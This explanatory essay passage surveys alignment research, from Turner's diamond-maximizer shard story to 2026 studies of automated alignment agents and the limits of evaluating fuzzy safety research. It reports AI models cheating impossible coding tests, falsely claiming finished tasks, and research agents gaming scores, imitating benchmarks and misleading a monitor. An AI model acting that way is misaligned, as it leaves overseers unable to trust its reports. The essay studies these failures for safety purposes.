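One participant asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts people's preferences and doesn't share them. Another answered that current models do care about our preferences, and that the real question is whether a powerful one would do so robustly. It would need to have no competing aims, generalise correctly to new situations, and keep behaving well under much stronger optimisation. People can test this version of the question, for example by trying to jailbreak a model, meaning trick it into complying with harmful requests. The second participant said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that nobody could jailbreak, even without extra filters.

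### Training an agent to want diamonds

A year before Barnett's post, Alex Turner had tried to show how training could give a machine a goal as well as knowledge. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he told what he considered a plausible story in which fairly simple techniques produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Like MIRI, he chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. His story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, and even if it makes fewer diamonds than it could. In outline, the training goes like this:

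1. Train a network to predict large amounts of varied data, so that it forms a concept of diamond.
2. Train it to imitate people who move towards diamonds in a simulation.
3. Reward it for getting near diamonds in further tasks, such as mazes.

Each reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If recognising a diamond was part of that computation, the network becomes more likely to approach diamonds in future. Turner calls such a learned influence a shard and expects an agent's values to consist of many shards that different situations activate.

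Unlike AIXI, this agent doesn't search through every possible plan for the one that some function rates highest. Turner considers it hopeless to write a function that correctly grades every plan an AI could imagine. In his story, the rewards only have to be right in situations that come up during training. The computing goes into learning the concept rather than maximizing a score.

In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares objected that this training would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, not a general intelligence. If the agent did acquire a goal related to diamonds, he expected it to pick up many others too, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, and being near a diamond. Turner replied that the agent might want these in addition to diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called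 this one of the main ways his story could go wrong, but he saw it as a research question rather than a fatal flaw. Another critic pointed out that the plan assumes perfect labels. If the labels contain mistakes, the agent may learn to want whatever the labeller takes for diamond.

How much harm extra goals do depends on how the agent combines them. Suppose it values a tonne of diamond at 10 and a tonne of glittering glass at 1, and its factory can make either one tonne of diamond or 1,000 tonnes of glass. If it adds up the value of everything it makes, it will make only glass, although it values a tonne of diamond ten times as much. Turner's agent need not add things up like this, because its shards respond to the situation it is in. But that leaves unexplained why the diamond shard would be in control when the agent designs the factory.

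Soares and Turner were also working on different problems. Arbital's problem calls for a program that makes roughly as much diamond as is physically possible, and Soares wanted to learn how to build a mind around one clean goal. He thought that a training scheme that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts doesn't help much with that. Turner's weaker standard seems more relevant for someone who only wants an AI that reliably makes some diamonds, provided the training works.

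### Models that know better

Experience with recent models gives mixed evidence about how well training shapes what a system does. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reviews several early worries, including that a network trained only to predict text would become an agent with its own aims. The essay puts the chance of this at 1 to 5%, down from an earlier 5 to 10%, because it hasn't happened even as developers have trained much larger networks.

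According to the same essay, the main problem of this kind in practice has been misaligned personas, where a model takes on an undesirable character. The essay describes the cases so far as easy because people can readily verify that these characters are misaligned. One reply was that the problem may not get much harder, because personas come from the training data, so they are no more capable than people.

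Other failures are harder to blame on a borrowed character. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder.

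These figures are what one would expect if a model can know what people want without acting on it. A model that can write working software can presumably explain that the tests are there to check whether the software works. But the figures fit other explanations too. An impossible task leaves no honest way to pass, so cheating on it is weak evidence of how often a model cheats when it could succeed. The cheating may also come from training flaws that developers know how to fix, and if the next round of training easily removed it, nobody would take it as evidence of a deep problem.

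### Putting agents to work on the problem

Developers may not have to find these fixes themselves. Soares and Fallenstein warned against leaving corrigibility to a machine that has a reason to deceive its programmers, but a machine might still do plenty of other alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley, tested how well AI agents could do some of it.

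They chose ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, cheating on a stated goal, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent repeated this cycle:

1. It read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then chose a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any result, and a monitor checked the code.
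3. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and posted the score.

The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data. A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores 43%, while one that closes half of each scores 50%. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

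| Test of the agents' methods | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark that the agents never saw | Better than the original model on all ten failures |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The improvement carried over |
| Audits in which another AI tries to provoke the failure over several turns | Better in almost every case |
| Ideas from experienced researchers, for seven of the failures | The agents' best method won on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average |

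The human ideas came from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could supply promising methods for people to refine. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to their results.

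Running five of the agents for a full 48 hours would cost about $960, at about $4 an hour each for the model. One researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one used around 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some training on alignment data, and the audit measured only those ten failures.

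### Whether these were the difficult failures

Chen and colleagues picked failures that people can already measure. They contrast these failures with tasks such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, for which people have no such benchmark to determine whether a method works. When a program can score the results, an unlimited computer could find a method that scores well by trying every training program of a given length. The agents therefore sped up a task in Soares's first class. People still chose the ten failures, approved the tests and decided which losses of ability were unacceptable.

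One result does bear on how a trained system behaves in situations its training data didn't cover, a problem that brute force leaves open. The agents' improvements generalised when they optimised several different benchmarks, but not when they optimised only one. An exhaustive search for the highest score might not have found improvements that generalise, because many networks could reach that score, including some that recognise the benchmark's style and behave well only there. Training seems to favour networks that have learned something more general. Counting the possible answers doesn't reveal this advantage, though nobody can yet reliably predict how far it extends.

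The benchmark scores also missed some differences that matter. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues made the agents choose more novel methods. The scores were as good as before or better, but in the audits the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

The agents sometimes cheated too. A monitor that read the full record of their work, including their reasoning, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases fell into more than one category). Only the repeated submissions reached the top three, and none of the methods the study reported involved cheating.

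These numbers are low, but the monitor could count only the cheating it detected. It ran on Opus 4.8, like most of the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or select only its best runs.

### Research that nobody can mark

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could fail disastrously even if no agent deliberately sabotages it. They consider a plan in which people and AI agents study the next, more capable agent and estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its successor, and each generation does more of the research. MIRI's proof-based agents faced the same successor problem, but this plan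 relies on a body of evidence instead of a proof.

Bowkis and colleagues call some alignment research crisp, such as proving a theorem, because experts can agree on whether the result is right. Other work is fuzzy, and people judge it badly. For example, researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial situation, and then judge how well the result predicts what it would do if the harm were real. Training an agent on human approval doesn't solve this, because approval is unreliable on these questions.

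Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors that reviewers notice 90% of the time and 100 that they notice 10% of the time. If training removes every error they notice, 100 errors remain, and 90 of them are the kind that reviewers usually miss. The papers have half as many errors as before, but a second round of review will find far less than half as many as the first. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In one example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

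Correct papers can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the initial chance that an agent is scheming is 20%, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. If they all rest on one assumption and so amount to a single piece of evidence, it falls only to 11%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and they can write papers much faster than people can identify those assumptions.

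Scientists usually recover from such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an ether, and physicists gave up the idea after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Being wrong for decades did little harm in that case, but developers of a powerful AI may learn of their mistake only after deploying the system.

An unlimited computer could combine correlated evidence correctly, given a description of how the pieces depend on one another. It could also replace much of the evidence with exhaustive testing. But people would still have to say which behaviour counts as misaligned, including behaviour they couldn't understand without help.

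Researchers could train agents on tasks that people can mark and rely on the skill carrying over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and then use that skill to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, good predictions of their results may be useless. Bowkis and colleagues cite a possible answer from a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether people can safely automate alignment research. Researchers would need to understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will carry over to the task they care about, even though they can't mark that task. Chen's held-out benchmarks are a small step towards this, since they show whether an improvement on one marked task carries over to another.

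Methods such as debate could instead break a difficult judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Debate was also designed for arguments in which each step follows from earlier ones, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related findings. They suggest testing new methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. If a method helps non-experts reach the experts' answers, it might also help experts with questions that are too hard for them.

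### Keeping up with less careful systems

A method that works may still be too expensive to use. Christiano and his colleagues at ARC required low cost in their search for an honest reporter. They wanted an aligned system to perform nearly as well as an unaligned one that costs the same. Otherwise, developers who skip the safety measures will have better products, and others may feel pressure to skip them too.

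Much of this difficulty comes from limited computing. If a careful check makes a system a hundred times slower, few companies will use it, but on an unlimited computer the delay disappears. Language models may also reduce the slowdown from some checks. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's argument suggested making a system reason in ordinary text that people can read, and expected this to be competitive with other designs and often better.

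Chen and colleagues give some evidence that known failures can be fixed without much training or loss of ability. Their methods took half an hour of training and largely preserved the abilities they measured. But their check for lost ability was fairly lenient. A method failed only if the trained model's range of likely scores lay entirely below the original model's. If the original model answered 60% of 500 questions correctly, each range would extend about four percentage points either way, so a loss of eight points could pass. They also checked only three areas of ability in the main experiments and acknowledge that their methods may harm others.

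Some drawbacks of alignment would remain even with unlimited computing power, because they result from how people measure performance. If a coding task is impossible, an honest model will fail the tests however long it thinks, while a model that cheats may pass. A developer who compares the two by their test scores will conclude that honesty made the first model worse.
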